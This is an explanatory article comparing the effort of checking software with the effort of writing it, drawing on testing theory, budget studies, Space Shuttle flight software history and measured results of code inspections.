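# The Cost of Checking Software Compared with the Cost of Writing It

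## What it means to check software, and how the effort is measured

Checking software means finding out whether a program behaves as it should. People do this by running the program on sample inputs, reading its code, attacking it, or proving theorems about it. Checking has usually taken more effort than writing the program, and the gap grows with the certainty required. Engineers have recorded this effort since the 1960s, and their figures matter more now that AI systems write code faster than anyone can read it.

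Estimates of the cost of checking software are hard to compare. One team counts only its test department's hours as checking, while another adds the time spent repairing everything the testers found. This section therefore defines its terms first.

### Specifications, defects and vulnerabilities

A specification states what a program must do. Verification means checking that the software meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification describes what users need. Easterbrook (2010), in *The difference between verification and validation*, gives the usual mnemonic that verification checks whether a team is building the system right and validation checks whether it is building the right system. He considers verification fairly objective, because a precise specification leaves little to argue over, and validation very subjective. In a reply to a reader, he also attributed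 most software-related accidents to poor validation, but gave no figures.

Lecture slides by Easterbrook (2004) describe an aircraft that should allow reverse thrust (engine power that slows a landing plane) only while it is moving on the runway. The flight computer cannot detect a runway directly, so the specification requires the software to enable reverse thrust exactly when sensors on the wheels send pulses. This works if the wheels turn when the plane is rolling on the runway and at no other time. If the wheels keep spinning for a few seconds after take-off, the pulses continue and the software enables reverse thrust in the air, as specified. Verifying the code against the specification would not expose this problem, because the error is in the assumption about the wheels, which someone has to question.

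NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the agency's procedure for its independent checking teams, divides the job into three questions: whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. Only the first has a natural stopping point, because nobody can list everything a program should not do.

A defect is a fault in code that can make it behave wrongly. *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, notes that users experience failures, not defects. A defect may sit in a program for years before anyone supplies the input that triggers it.

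A vulnerability is a defect an attacker can use, though security organisations often define the term more broadly. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, also includes configuration choices, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. Someone who reads only source code will not find a weakness that an administrator left in the settings. NASA warns its analysts that attackers cannot exploit every vulnerable component, because they need a way in and a path through the system to something worth damaging.

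Triage is sorting reported problems by whether they are real and whether they are urgent, and it takes time. A false positive is a reported problem that turns out not to be a defect.

### Why one failure is easier to show than none

Binary search is a standard way to find a value in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats on the rest.

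```
find(a, n, x):
    lo = 0
    hi = n - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) / 2
        if a[mid] == x: return mid
        if a[mid] < x:  lo = mid + 1
        else:           hi = mid - 1
    return "absent"
```

Here `lo` and `hi` mark the ends of the part of the list still being searched, and the division drops any fraction. The function returns the right answer on lists of one, ten or a thousand elements, whether the value is first, last or missing. Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, and then tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's version contained a bug, as did the one Bloch had written for the standard Java library. The bug stayed in the library for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

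The fault is in the line that computes `mid`. Java stores such a number in 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Suppose the program searches a list of 1.5 billion elements for a value near the end. On the first pass `lo` is 0, `hi` is 1,499,999,999 and `mid` is 749,999,999. The value lies in the upper half, so `lo` becomes 750,000,000. On the second pass `lo + hi` should be 2,249,999,999, which does not fit in 32 bits, so the result wraps round to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is a negative position, which does not exist in the list, and the program crashes. Writing `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` instead avoids the oversized sum. Nobody tested a list long enough to expose the fault because, as Bloch says, lists of a billion elements were unthinkable in the 1980s.

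One list and one value are enough to show that this function is wrong, but showing that it is right requires establishing a claim about every list and every value. A quiz on the Communications of the ACM website shows the same difference. A single bad case was enough to refute each of several faulty versions of binary search, but for the correct version readers had to find an argument.

Could a tester simply try everything? Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, did the sum for a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each the full set would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. Faster machines help less than one might hope. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, use a one-line function that adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2⁶⁴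 possible inputs, which at a billion tests a second comes to about 585 years. (The book's own figure of 30,000 years is a slip in the arithmetic.)

The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists exceptions to the claim in its title. A tester can try every input to a function that has only a few possible inputs, or prove that all inputs in a class behave alike and then try one from each class. Grouping inputs by intuition is risky. In binary search, short and long lists seem to belong to one class, but in a long enough list the sum of two indices can overflow.

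Larger programs tend to be less likely to be correct. Dijkstra observed that if each component of a program is correct with probability p, a program of N components is correct with probability roughly pᴺ. When p is 0.999, a program of 1,000 components has about a 0.37 probability of being correct.

### Five levels of assurance

Assurance is justified confidence that software has a stated property, such as correctness or resistance to attack. It comes in degrees, and *software assurance*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a "level of confidence". Five levels recur in the record, and the cost of checking is hard to interpret without knowing which level a team was aiming for.

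At the lowest level of checking, a program passes its tests. This shows that it gave the right answers on inputs somebody chose, and any wider claim is extrapolation. Most of the effort goes into writing the tests, since running them again takes little work.

At the next level of checking, a person reads the code. A reader can think about inputs that nobody ran, and one who knows 32-bit arithmetic might well notice that `(lo + hi)` can overflow, though Bentley's readers apparently missed it for two decades. The effort depends on the review rate, which is the number of lines a person reads per hour while looking for defects. At 200 lines an hour, one reader needs 50 hours for a 10,000-line program. The review rate also affects what the reader notices.

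Another kind of check is a security audit, in which paid outside specialists attack the software for a limited time to find vulnerabilities. An auditor would build the billion-element list on purpose, because an attacker may want to crash the program. A clean audit shows only that these specialists found nothing more with the time and access they had.

At the fourth level, an outside body has certified the software. An evaluator checks the product, and often its documents and development process, against a published standard. *Software Assurance Glossary* quotes one such standard, the Common Criteria for security products, which defines assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security objectives. Certification adds independence and a trail of evidence that a buyer can rely on. It doesn't necessarily examine the code more deeply than an audit does, so the levels are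 not strictly ordered here, and an uncertified program that skilled attackers have spent months trying to break may be safer than a certified one.

The most thorough way to check software is a proof, which covers all inputs. The people doing the proof first write a formal specification, a statement in mathematical language of what the program must do. They then prove that the code meets the specification, and in a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof assistant checks every step. The best-known large example is the operating-system kernel seL4. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that such a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. The essay accidentally includes an example, since its own specification for a tiny list function fails when a value appears in the list twice.

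The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for an assurance claim to hold, including models and tools. The trusted computing base of Bentley's pencil-and-paper proof included an unstated assumption that adding two whole numbers gives their sum. This is not always true of 32-bit numbers, so a machine-checked proof based on the actual rules of 32-bit arithmetic would have failed at the addition.

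Static analysis and lightweight formal methods do not belong to any one level. Static analysis automatically searches source code for defects without running it. Lightweight formal methods use formal specifications to find bugs in designs or code without a full proof. Automatic tools of this kind are limited because, as Alan Turing proved, no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. Pezzè and Young explain that almost every interesting question about program behaviour contains this problem, so a general method must err somewhere. Testing errs by accepting faulty code, and many analysers err by flagging sound code. These false positives take hours to triage.

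### The checking-to-writing ratio

The checking-to-writing ratio is the effort spent checking a piece of code divided by the effort spent writing it, with both measured in the same unit. For large projects the unit is usually the person-year, the work one person does in a year, or the person-month, a twelfth of that. The difficult part is deciding what to count as checking and what to count as writing.

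In a hypothetical project, the programmers spend 200 hours on design, 200 on coding and 100 on testing their own work as they go. A separate team tests for 300 hours. Building a test tool takes 200 hours, and repairs take 100.

| Counted as checking | Counted as writing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Test team (300 hours) | Design, coding, programmers' own tests (500 hours) | 0.6 |
| Test team, programmers' own tests (400) | Design, coding (400) | 1.0 |
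| The same, plus tool and repairs (700) | Design, coding (400) | 1.75 |
| The same (700) | Coding alone (200) | 3.5 |

All four rows describe the same work, and a reasonable manager could defend any of them. The programmers' own tests are the hardest item to place because they get counted as coding time. RIT notes this, and also that programmers go over their code with extra care before an inspection but nobody logs those hours as checking. The slides also separate the cost of looking for defects from the cost of fixing them and retesting, which is sensible because repair costs depend on how bad the code was to begin with.

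If ten projects share the test tool, each should count 20 of the tool's 200 hours, which lowers the ratio of checking effort to writing effort. Maintenance often raises it, because a ten-line change can require another run of the whole test suite, a new audit or a revised proof. The ratio at first release may therefore differ considerably from the ratio over the program's life.

Lines of code are easier to measure than hours because a computer can count them, but the count depends heavily on the programming language, the writer's style and whether borrowed libraries are included. It also depends on the use of code generators, which can produce thousands of lines in moments. Ten lines of proof per line of code does not mean ten hours of proving per hour of coding. Some sources instead report checking as a share of the budget, which must be converted to a ratio. If checking takes a share s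 of all effort and writing takes the rest, the ratio of checking to writing is s / (1 − s), so a share of half gives a ratio of 1 and a share of 80 per cent gives a ratio of 4.

The ratio of checking effort to writing effort rises when checking takes more work or when writing takes less, so a higher ratio does not always mean more total effort. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of writing and 100 of checking, a ratio of 1. If the checking triples, the ratio rises to 3 and total effort doubles to 400 hours. If instead the writing falls to 10 hours, as it might with an AI system, the ratio rises to 10 but total effort falls to 110 hours. Checking is then 91 per cent of the work, so any large further saving has to come from there.

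### How many defects are left

A low ratio might mean efficient checking or hardly any checking at all. To tell which, one needs the detection rate, the share of the defects present that a check finds. The defects that escape follow from it:

defects left = defects introduced × (1 − detection rate)

*CS2 Software Engineering note 3* (2002), a University of Edinburgh teaching handout, gives an example with made-up numbers. A program contains 2,500 defects, and people reading the code find 70 per cent of them, which leaves 750 for testing. Each defect takes half an hour to find by reading and eight hours to find by testing afterwards, so finding the first 1,750 takes 875 hours and finding the last 750 would take 6,000.

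The proportions missed by successive checks multiply. If testing finds 40 per cent of the 750 that the readers missed, 450 remain, and the two checks together have caught 82 per cent. This calculation holds only if testing finds 40 per cent of what the readers missed, rather than 40 per cent of everything. A second check often misses what the first one missed, as when two readers both fail to think about overflow.

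Repairs also introduce new defects. An illustration in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) assumes that 7 per cent of them do. At that rate, the 1,750 repairs in the Edinburgh example would add about 120 defects, so roughly 870 would go forward to testing instead of 750. Bloch's article contains an example, as a reader pointed out in 2008 that his original repair for C and C++ relied on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee.

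Nobody knows how many defects were introduced, so the usual workaround is to wait for users to report the ones that were missed. Jones adds the defects customers report in the first 90 days after release to those the developers found beforehand. If the developers found 90 and customers reported 10, the detection rate is 90 per cent. He notes that another body counts for only 30 days, and so gets higher rates. Software with few users will also have a high detection rate, because few people can report defects.

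The formula implies that a team writing more code, with the same density of defects, must find a larger share of them to keep the number that remain from rising. Suppose the Edinburgh team writes ten times as much code, introducing 25,000 defects. If it still finds 70 per cent of them, 7,500 remain. To keep that number at 750, it has to find 97 per cent.

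## Test budgets and the Space Shuttle flight software, 1960s to 2011

The usual estimate is that testing takes half of a software project. It comes from the large projects of the 1960s, and some of the people who reported it measured calendar time while others measured effort. Few organisations have published enough detail to show what their testing achieved. NASA did, at least in part, for the flight software the Space Shuttle used from 1981 to 2011. That software was among the most expensive per line in the United States.

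### Half the schedule

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks drew on his time managing OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. He allotted a third of a project's schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and a quarter to testing the whole system. Under this rule, testing takes half the schedule, three times as long as coding.

Brooks's fractions describe calendar time. If ten people plan and code for a year and thirty people then test for a year, testing takes half the schedule but three quarters of the effort. He treated debugging as part of testing, so his half includes the time spent fixing bugs. He based the rule on his experience, though he added that few of the projects he examined had planned to spend half their schedule on testing and that most ended up doing so. He blamed the optimism of programmers, who expect fewer bugs than there turn out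 to be.

In the early 1970s, Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defence contractor TRW, published figures in which "checkout and test" took between 44 and 50 per cent of the effort on large military, space and operating-system projects, including the SAGE air-defence network and the Gemini spacecraft. For scientific and business programs, the share was closer to 30 per cent. Checkout meant running the program and fixing it until it worked, so these shares include debugging. Engineers rounded the figures to a 40-20-40 rule for design, coding and testing.

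Boehm's later figures for testing are much lower. COCOMO, the cost model he published in 1981, groups programmers' tests of their own code with coding. On that basis, integration and system testing made up roughly a sixth of the effort on small, familiar projects and a third on very large projects whose software was embedded in other equipment. Much of the drop comes from counting programmers' tests as coding, since the cost of testing had not halved in the meantime.

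Recent figures mostly come from the World Quality Report, an annual survey of IT executives that the consultancy Capgemini publishes with partners. Respondents put quality assurance and testing at 18 per cent of the IT budget in 2012, 35 per cent in 2015 and 23 per cent in 2019. Companies are unlikely to have nearly doubled the share in three years and then reversed most of the increase. The figures are executives' estimates, and the publishers sell testing services. An IT budget also covers hardware, licences and running costs, so the share does not give the ratio of checking costs to writing costs.

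| Figure | What it divides | Testing's share | Repairs included? | Testing ÷ everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 1975 | Calendar time | 50% | Yes | 1.0 |
| Boehm, early 1970s, large projects | Effort | 44–50% | Yes | 0.8–1.0 |
| Boehm, 1981 | Effort, with programmers' own tests under coding | about 16–34% | In part | 0.2–0.5 |
| World Quality Report, 2012–2019 | IT budget | 18–35% | Unclear | Not meaningful |

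A reasonable estimate is that checking software costs about as much as writing it on ordinary large projects, if checking includes debugging and writing includes design. Checking costs about three times as much as coding alone.

### Do late repairs cost a hundred times more?

People who argue for more testing often cite NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002). The Research Triangle Institute, under contract to NIST, estimated that poor testing costs the American economy $59.5 billion a year, including developers' extra debugging and repair and the trouble that failures cause users. The report does not cover testing's share of a budget. Hayes, in *Real Money*, told her fellow testers that they now had an ally in making the business case for their work.

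The estimate is less precise than it looks. The researchers concentrated on two groups of industries. Accountancy Age's *Poor software costs US economy a fortune* (2002) gives their estimate of the loss to car and aerospace manufacturers as $1.8 billion, and the figure for financial services was about $3.3 billion. Over nine tenths of the total therefore comes from extrapolating to the rest of the economy. The estimate also leaves out home users and government, as Weiss pointed out in Science News, so the true figure might be higher.

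NIST estimated that better testing tools could save $22.2 billion of the total. The saving would come from finding more errors closer to the stage where developers make them. NIST reported that over half of errors were found only later in development or after sale. The estimate depends on an older claim that a defect becomes much more expensive to fix the longer it remains in the software.

Boehm made that claim famous. In 1976, and again in his 1981 book, he plotted data from TRW, IBM, GTE and other sources, and showed that fixing a requirements error after delivery could cost a hundred times as much as fixing it while the requirements were still on paper. For small projects the multiple was more like four to six. The increase is plausible because an engineer who catches the error early only has to rewrite a sentence, whereas after delivery somebody has to change the design, code, tests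 and manuals, rerun the tests and get the new version to every customer.

The data on how much more defects cost to fix later are weaker than the explanation for why they cost more. Textbooks repeat similar multiples and credit them to IBM's "Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, who investigated a number of such claims in *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, could trace this one only to some training notes, and no underlying study has turned up.

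Cost per defect is also misleading because it includes the fixed effort of testing. Suppose a test campaign takes 100 hours to prepare and run, and each repair takes 2 hours. If the testers find 50 defects, the average is 4 hours per defect. If the code was better and they find only 2, the average is 52 hours. The late defects look thirteen times as expensive, although each repair took the same time. Defects that survive to a late stage may also be harder ones that would have taken a long time to fix at any point.

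Menzies and colleagues tested the claim in a 2017 paper, using records from 171 projects between 2006 and 2014. They found that issues did not consistently take longer to resolve when teams dealt with them later. Those teams had trained in one disciplined way of working, so the result may not carry over to messier projects, but it is enough to rule out the hundredfold rise as a general law.

A repair to the Shuttle's software in August 1984 suggests that the cost of a late repair depends largely on what is waiting for it. Engineers at IBM, which wrote the main flight program, worried about the unit that releases the booster rockets and the fuel tank. If two software modules happened to run in the same twenty-fifth of a second, the gap between the "arm" and "fire" commands came out wrong. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, gives the chance of this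 as one in six. Everyone expected the hardware to cope, but a hurried test hours before launch showed that it would not. Programmers wrote a patch that worked. The main expense was holding the Shuttle on the pad for two more days, a kind of cost that most software repairs don't involve.

### What NASA paid

The Shuttle needed active control during ascent and descent, so its software was critical from the start. Four computers ran identical copies of the primary program and compared their results several hundred times a second. A fifth ran a backup program written by a different contractor, Rockwell, in case the primary program had a fatal error. An IBM unit in Houston wrote the primary software. The unit passed through several corporate owners after 1994.

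In 1992 a committee began to examine the shuttle's flight software work because NASA wanted to stop paying for one layer of checking. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), gives the fullest account of the cost. It puts the primary program at about 400,000 lines and the backup at about 90,000. The whole effort cost well over $100 million a year, including about $60 million for the development contractors and $24 million for the laboratory where NASA tested the software on real flight hardware.

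The most commonly quoted figure is lower. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 2007), a Fast Company article first published in 1996, describes a group of 260 people with a budget of $35 million a year. This covers only the primary-software group, a few years later. *Statistical Software Engineering* (National Research Council, 1996) reports about 275 people, who also maintained 1.4 million lines of supporting code for building, simulating and testing the flight program. They held this code to the same standard as the flight code because a fault in it could hide a flight code error.

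Neither committee nor Fishman calculates a cost per line, and the result depends heavily on which lines are counted. By the time the Shuttle was flying, most of the program already existed, and the contractors were changing it about once a year. The National Research Council lists the number of lines changed in each release from 1983 to 1991, about 152,000 in total, including 60,000 in the last two releases, in 1990 and 1991.

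| Yearly spending | Lines | Dollars per line |
|---|---|---|
| $35 million, primary-software group, 1996 | All 420,000 lines | 83 |
| $60 million, development contractors, early 1990s | 30,000 changed a year (1990–91) | 2,000 |
| $84 million, contractors and test laboratory | 30,000 changed a year (1990–91) | 2,800 |
| $60 million, development contractors | 17,000 changed a year (1983–91 average) | 3,600 |

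The $83 figure is the cost of keeping one line in service for a year. The larger figures are closer to the cost of a new or changed line, but they are rough because they mix different years and the contractors also did other work. With 275 people and 30,000 changed lines a year, the average was about 110 lines per person. Evaluators who certify software also quote costs per line, and those figures likewise depend on whether the count includes all lines or only new and changed ones.

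The published figures give only a minimum for how much of this money went on checking. The test laboratory and the outside checkers cost about $27 million, against $60 million for the development contractors, a ratio of 0.45. But the contractors also had large verification teams of their own. If half their money went on checking, which is only a guess, the ratio rises to about 1.9. That is higher than the ratio for Boehm's large projects, but by less than the price per line would suggest, so NASA seems to have paid more for writing the software as well as for checking it.

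### Coders and verifiers

Writing the code was slow because so much of the work came first, about a third of the total according to Fishman. NASA and the contractor began by agreeing on paper exactly what each change should do. The specification for an upgrade that let the Shuttle navigate by satellite ran to 2,500 pages for 6,366 altered lines of code. A release took up to 28 months, so the teams always had several under way.

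Coders and verifiers worked in separate groups under separate managers. The coders tried to deliver code in which the verifiers would find no errors, and the verifiers tried to find as many as they could. The coders began holding formal inspections, which were moderated line-by-line readings of the code, partly to find errors before the verifiers did. The verifiers complained that this reduced their testing time. Pat McLellan, a senior manager, told Fishman that the coders were more careful simply because the other group existed.

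The physicist Richard Feynman looked at this arrangement in 1986 as a member of the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger. His appendix to its report is scathing about how NASA judged the safety of the engines and booster rockets, but he made an exception for the software. He wrote that the verifiers behaved like a suspicious customer, and that when they found an error at that late stage, which had happened only about six times, everyone treated it as serious and studied where it had come from.

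Feynman also opposed cutting back the tests to save money, which some managers had suggested because the software had already flown so often. He objected that a small change in one part of a program can unexpectedly disrupt another part. If NASA wanted to save money, he argued, it should ask for fewer changes and keep testing each one properly.

After the Challenger accident, NASA hired Intermetrics to check the software independently of IBM and Rockwell. By 1992 the team had shrunk from 40 people to 24, at $3.2 million a year, and NASA planned to drop it. The National Research Council committee found that the team had filed four reports of errors in how the primary and backup programs worked together, all of the most serious kind. One of those errors could have shut down every main engine. The team cost about 3 per cent of the total, and NASA agreed to keep it.

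### Correcting the process

The group recorded every error it made in a database that by 1996 went back almost 20 years. According to Fishman, each entry listed when and how someone found the error, how it got into the program, and why each earlier check missed it. The group used this history to build models that predicted how many errors a new version should contain. If the coders and verifiers found fewer than predicted, they kept looking until the count matched the forecast.

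The database also supported a fixed response to each fault, described in the National Research Council's 1996 case study. The team removed the fault, identified its root cause, changed whatever part of the process had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults.

Fishman gives an example of that last search. During crew training, the Shuttle's robot arm stopped when its wrist came close to a full turn, because a rounding error made the software calculate that the wrist had gone past it. The fault was a nuisance but not dangerous. The group still looked for the same kind of rounding elsewhere and found eight cases. Seven were harmless, but the eighth, in the routine that points the main antenna, could have cut off contact with the ground.

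After a report about arithmetic precision, NASA's software board told the contractors to look for other places where the program mixed precise numbers with less precise ones. Intermetrics built a tool that found over 3,400 such places in the primary program. To save money, the board then limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which excluded the routine that calculates engine firings for a rendezvous in orbit.

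In May 1992 the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour were trying to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite when that routine failed to settle on an answer. It held the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision, but the limits on the calculation were in single precision, with about half as many digits. The crew nearly abandoned the rescue before controllers on the ground sent up a value that worked. The National Research Council committee thought that Intermetrics might well have caught the error if it had been free to continue. IBM could truthfully say that the code had passed every test, because it matched its requirements, which specified the precision of those variables. The code had therefore passed verification, but validation had failed to catch the error in the requirements.

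### What got through

In the early 1990s IBM's shuttle software group found about 80 per cent of errors through its own checks before assembling a release, and 98 per cent before delivering it. By 1996, according to Fishman, the group found 85 per cent before formal testing and 99.9 per cent before delivery. Although he calls the software bug-free, he reports one error in each of the last three versions and 17 in total across the last 11. He gives no source for his claim that commercial programs of the same complexity would have 5,000.

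By Fishman's figures, one error in a thousand escaped and about one escaped per version. He does not mention it, but this implies that the group made and removed roughly a thousand errors each time. For a release with 30,000 changed lines, that is about 33 errors per thousand lines, which is not an especially low rate. Both inputs are rounded figures from a magazine, so the result is only a rough indication, but it suggests that most of the software's quality came from removing errors.

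Fishman's count of seventeen errors includes only those found by 1996. James Orr, who worked on the primary software for decades, published a history of its worst errors after the last flight. He writes that over 300 errors were still in the program when Challenger was lost in January 1986, and that finding them took the next 25 years. Both figures can be correct if Fishman's covers errors specific to recent versions and Orr's includes older errors that were in every version. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), who studied releases of the Shuttle software, warn that some traditional defect measures do not work for a system that goes through many releases.

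Some of the errors could have killed a crew. In September 1981, astronauts preparing for the second flight were using a ground simulator to practise an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary computers froze. The cause was a module that a third engine failure could restart before its first run had finished, if the restart came between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second failure. The module then used a number that had not yet been set, and the computer jumped to an arbitrary point in the program and ended up doing nothing but logging the same error every 345 microseconds. All four computers ran the same program, so they failed together. Ten seconds later, the backup program took over.

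Five years later IBM's verifiers found a related fault that had flown on 24 missions, starting with the first. It too would have caused harm only if engines failed at a particular moment. This time the backup would not have helped, because the fault would have left the steering jets without fuel.

Orr estimates that about 55 errors of this severity were found before the first flight, out of 2,764 in total. This is a projection based on a rate of one in fifty that analysts worked out later. Another 16 were reported in released versions between 1981 and the 1993 assessment. Eight or nine of those were in code that flew; the National Research Council's chapter gives both numbers. None of them was triggered in flight, but twelve less severe errors were, and three of those threatened a mission.

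The dangerous errors needed several things to go wrong at once, and the committee found that inspections paid little attention to such cases. Herbert Hecht had reached the same view in an earlier study of the error reports. He estimated that better handling of rare conditions could prevent over half of the failures that appeared in late testing, and over two thirds of the most severe ones. A careful reader who compares code with its requirements will not think of a third engine failing 1.2 seconds after the second unless the requirements mention it.

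The software's record in flight was still very good. NASA's risk analysts estimated the chance that a software error would destroy the Shuttle during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight, allowing for its ejection seats, and at 1 in 4,400 near the end of the programme. The astronaut Mike Mullane wrote in Amazing Stories (2015) that crews flew all 135 missions without engaging the backup software.

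### What drove the cost and what others could copy

Writing 2,500 pages of specification for 6,366 lines of code was expensive, because it took skilled people months and the customer had to read and agree to every page. Fishman nevertheless thought the main practices were cheap. Planning before coding, changing nothing without a written specification and keeping complete records are standard in other branches of engineering, and he did not think they accounted for the expense. He was partly right, since the four-step response to a fault needs no special equipment.

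Much of the rest went on things that most projects would never need. The Shuttle had its own programming language, and its computers had so little memory that the program had to be loaded in pieces during the flight. NASA also ran a dedicated facility for developing, simulating and testing the software, which with its predecessor operated from 1972 to 2011 (Mangieri, Garman and Vice). Even so, test time was scarce. Orr recalls a calibration test in the years before the first flight that needed 18 hours on the test computer. He had three hours each weekend, so a single run took six or seven weeks.

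The constant changes also added to the expense. NASA and its contractors changed the requirements over 2,000 times between 1975 and the first flight, according to a column in *Communications of the ACM*, and each annual release afterwards went through the full sequence of checks. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* describes about nine months of simulator testing for a typical change, followed by six more in a NASA laboratory. Much of that time hardly depended on the size of the change, so small releases cost a lot per line, and Feynman's advice to ask for fewer changes was sound.

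The group also had advantages beyond its budget, including maintaining one program for one expert customer for thirty years. The column in Communications of the ACM rejects claims that the software was perfect and gives much of the credit to people who stayed for whole careers and often had astronauts for neighbours. It also suggests that the tiny memory helped by keeping out unneeded features, and traces most of the errors that got through to lapses in the process or periods of low morale.

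A company can adopt a four-step procedure in a week, but a stable workforce takes longer to build, and the Shuttle group itself had trouble keeping one. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, says morale and staff turnover were recurring problems, worst between 1993 and 1998, as the aerospace industry consolidated. Fishman's description of a calm office with regular hours dates from the middle of those years.

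## Formal inspection and its measured yield, 1976 to 2006

The Shuttle's coders held formal inspections, a method Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the early 1970s for operating-system code. Ordinary projects could copy the method because an inspection needs only a room and a few trained people. Researchers also measured it in working companies, and their results support careful reading more than they support the rest of Fagan's procedure.

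### Fagan's procedure

Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, recommended inspecting a program's detailed design, and then its code once it compiled cleanly and before anyone tested it. He recommended a team of four: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. The moderator runs the inspection and should preferably come from an unrelated project. They must be a competent programmer but need not be an expert on the program.

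In a design inspection, the designer first explains the work to the team. Code inspections omit this step. In both, each member then studies the material alone, using a checklist and a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often. With Fagan's code checklist, for instance, they check whether each branch tests the right condition and whether each call to another module passes the right parameters.

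At the meeting, one member, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. With Bentley's binary search, a colleague might object that the sum of the two indices could overflow. The moderator records the error with its type and severity, and the team moves on without trying to solve it, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time.

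Afterwards the author corrects every error on the list and the moderator checks the corrections. If more than 5 per cent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again. Fagan also insisted that managers never use the results to judge programmers.

His planning figures for operating-system code were 125 lines an hour for each person preparing and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. He limited sessions to two hours, because most teams find fewer errors after that, and allowed two sessions a day, so a team can cover at most 600 lines a day. For 1,000 lines of code, four people need 8 hours each to prepare and nearly 7 to meet, about 59 person-hours in all, and repairs take another 16. A design inspection takes close to 100 person-hours with repairs, so the two inspections together take about a person-month.

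In one operating-system project, the two inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 lines in 1975. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines, and unit testing found 8 more. Nobody found any others in acceptance testing or in six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82 per cent of the known errors. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with the 62 that Aetna's estimating software had predicted.

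Both rates are probably too high, since they leave out errors that nobody had found yet. The saving at Aetna also depends on how accurate the estimate was. Fagan's most useful figures come from another IBM sample, where he measured which inspections saved more time than they took. For every thousand lines, the design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours and the code inspection saved 51, but a further inspection after unit testing took 20 hours more than it saved.

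Fagan warned that IBM's results might not apply everywhere, and IBM told customers in *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) to set their own checklists and time estimates. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), Fagan still held that inspections lowered development costs, though by then he ran a firm that taught the method.

### Reading compared with testing

Fagan did not compare inspection with the same hours spent on testing. Victor Basili and Richard Selby came closer in an experiment published in 1987, with 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. Each person checked three short programs with known faults, using a different method for each. The first method was to read the code, work out what each small piece did, and build up a description of the whole to compare with the specification. The second was to test the program against its specification without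 seeing the code, and the third was to write tests that ran every statement.

The professionals found the most faults by reading, and found about 80 per cent more per hour than by testing. No method was faster for the students, and one of the two student groups found similar numbers of faults with each method. Reading exposed more errors in how parts of a program pass data to each other, while testing against the specification exposed more faults in the program's flow of control. Readers also judged most accurately what share of the faults they had found. They worked alone and held no meetings, so the result supports reading but is only weak evidence about Fagan's procedure.

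### Inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's unmanned planetary missions, adopted inspections in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 of them from five projects. In an average inspection, five people spent a combined 27.7 hours on 35 pages and found 4.2 major defects and 13 minor ones. A major defect was one that would make the system fail in operation or miss a requirement.

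Finding a defect took 1.1 staff-hours on average, and fixing and checking it took another half hour. Other JPL projects reported 5 to 17 hours to fix each defect during testing, so inspection appears to take far less time. If only the major defects count, though, the same inspections took 6.6 hours for each one, which is within the range for testing. The time saved therefore depends on how many of the minor defects would have needed fixing later.

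Only 34 of the 203 inspections covered source code. The rest covered requirements, designs and test documents. A curve that Kelly and colleagues fitted to the data implies about six times as many defects per page in requirements as in code. That is a good reason to inspect documents too, since testers can faithfully check code against a faulty requirement, as happened with the Shuttle's rendezvous routine. The researchers discarded eleven reports of inspections that had broken basic rules, so the averages describe inspections done properly.

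JPL also found that teams caught about three times as many code defects per page as single reviewers did. But a team spends several people's time on each page, so it may not find more defects per person-hour.

### The Lucent experiment

Neither Fagan nor JPL assigned teams at random, so a good result might have come from good reviewers or easy code. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) did, in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, during an 18-month project at Lucent Technologies. Six developers were writing a compiler for the company's telephone switches, with over 55,000 new lines of C++. For each piece of code, usually about 300 lines, the researchers drew one, two or four reviewers from a pool of eleven. Some pieces went to two teams, and for some of those the author had to fix the defects found in the first session before the second began. The project completed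 88 inspections.

One-person teams found the fewest defects, and four-person teams found no more than two-person teams. Two teams found no more than one team with the same total number of people. Repairing the code between sessions did not help either, and with two-person teams it doubled the median wait for the meeting, from about 10 working days to 20. The researchers dropped that arrangement after four inspections, so the size of the delay is uncertain. Delays matter because a typical release of the switch software needed about 1,500 inspections.

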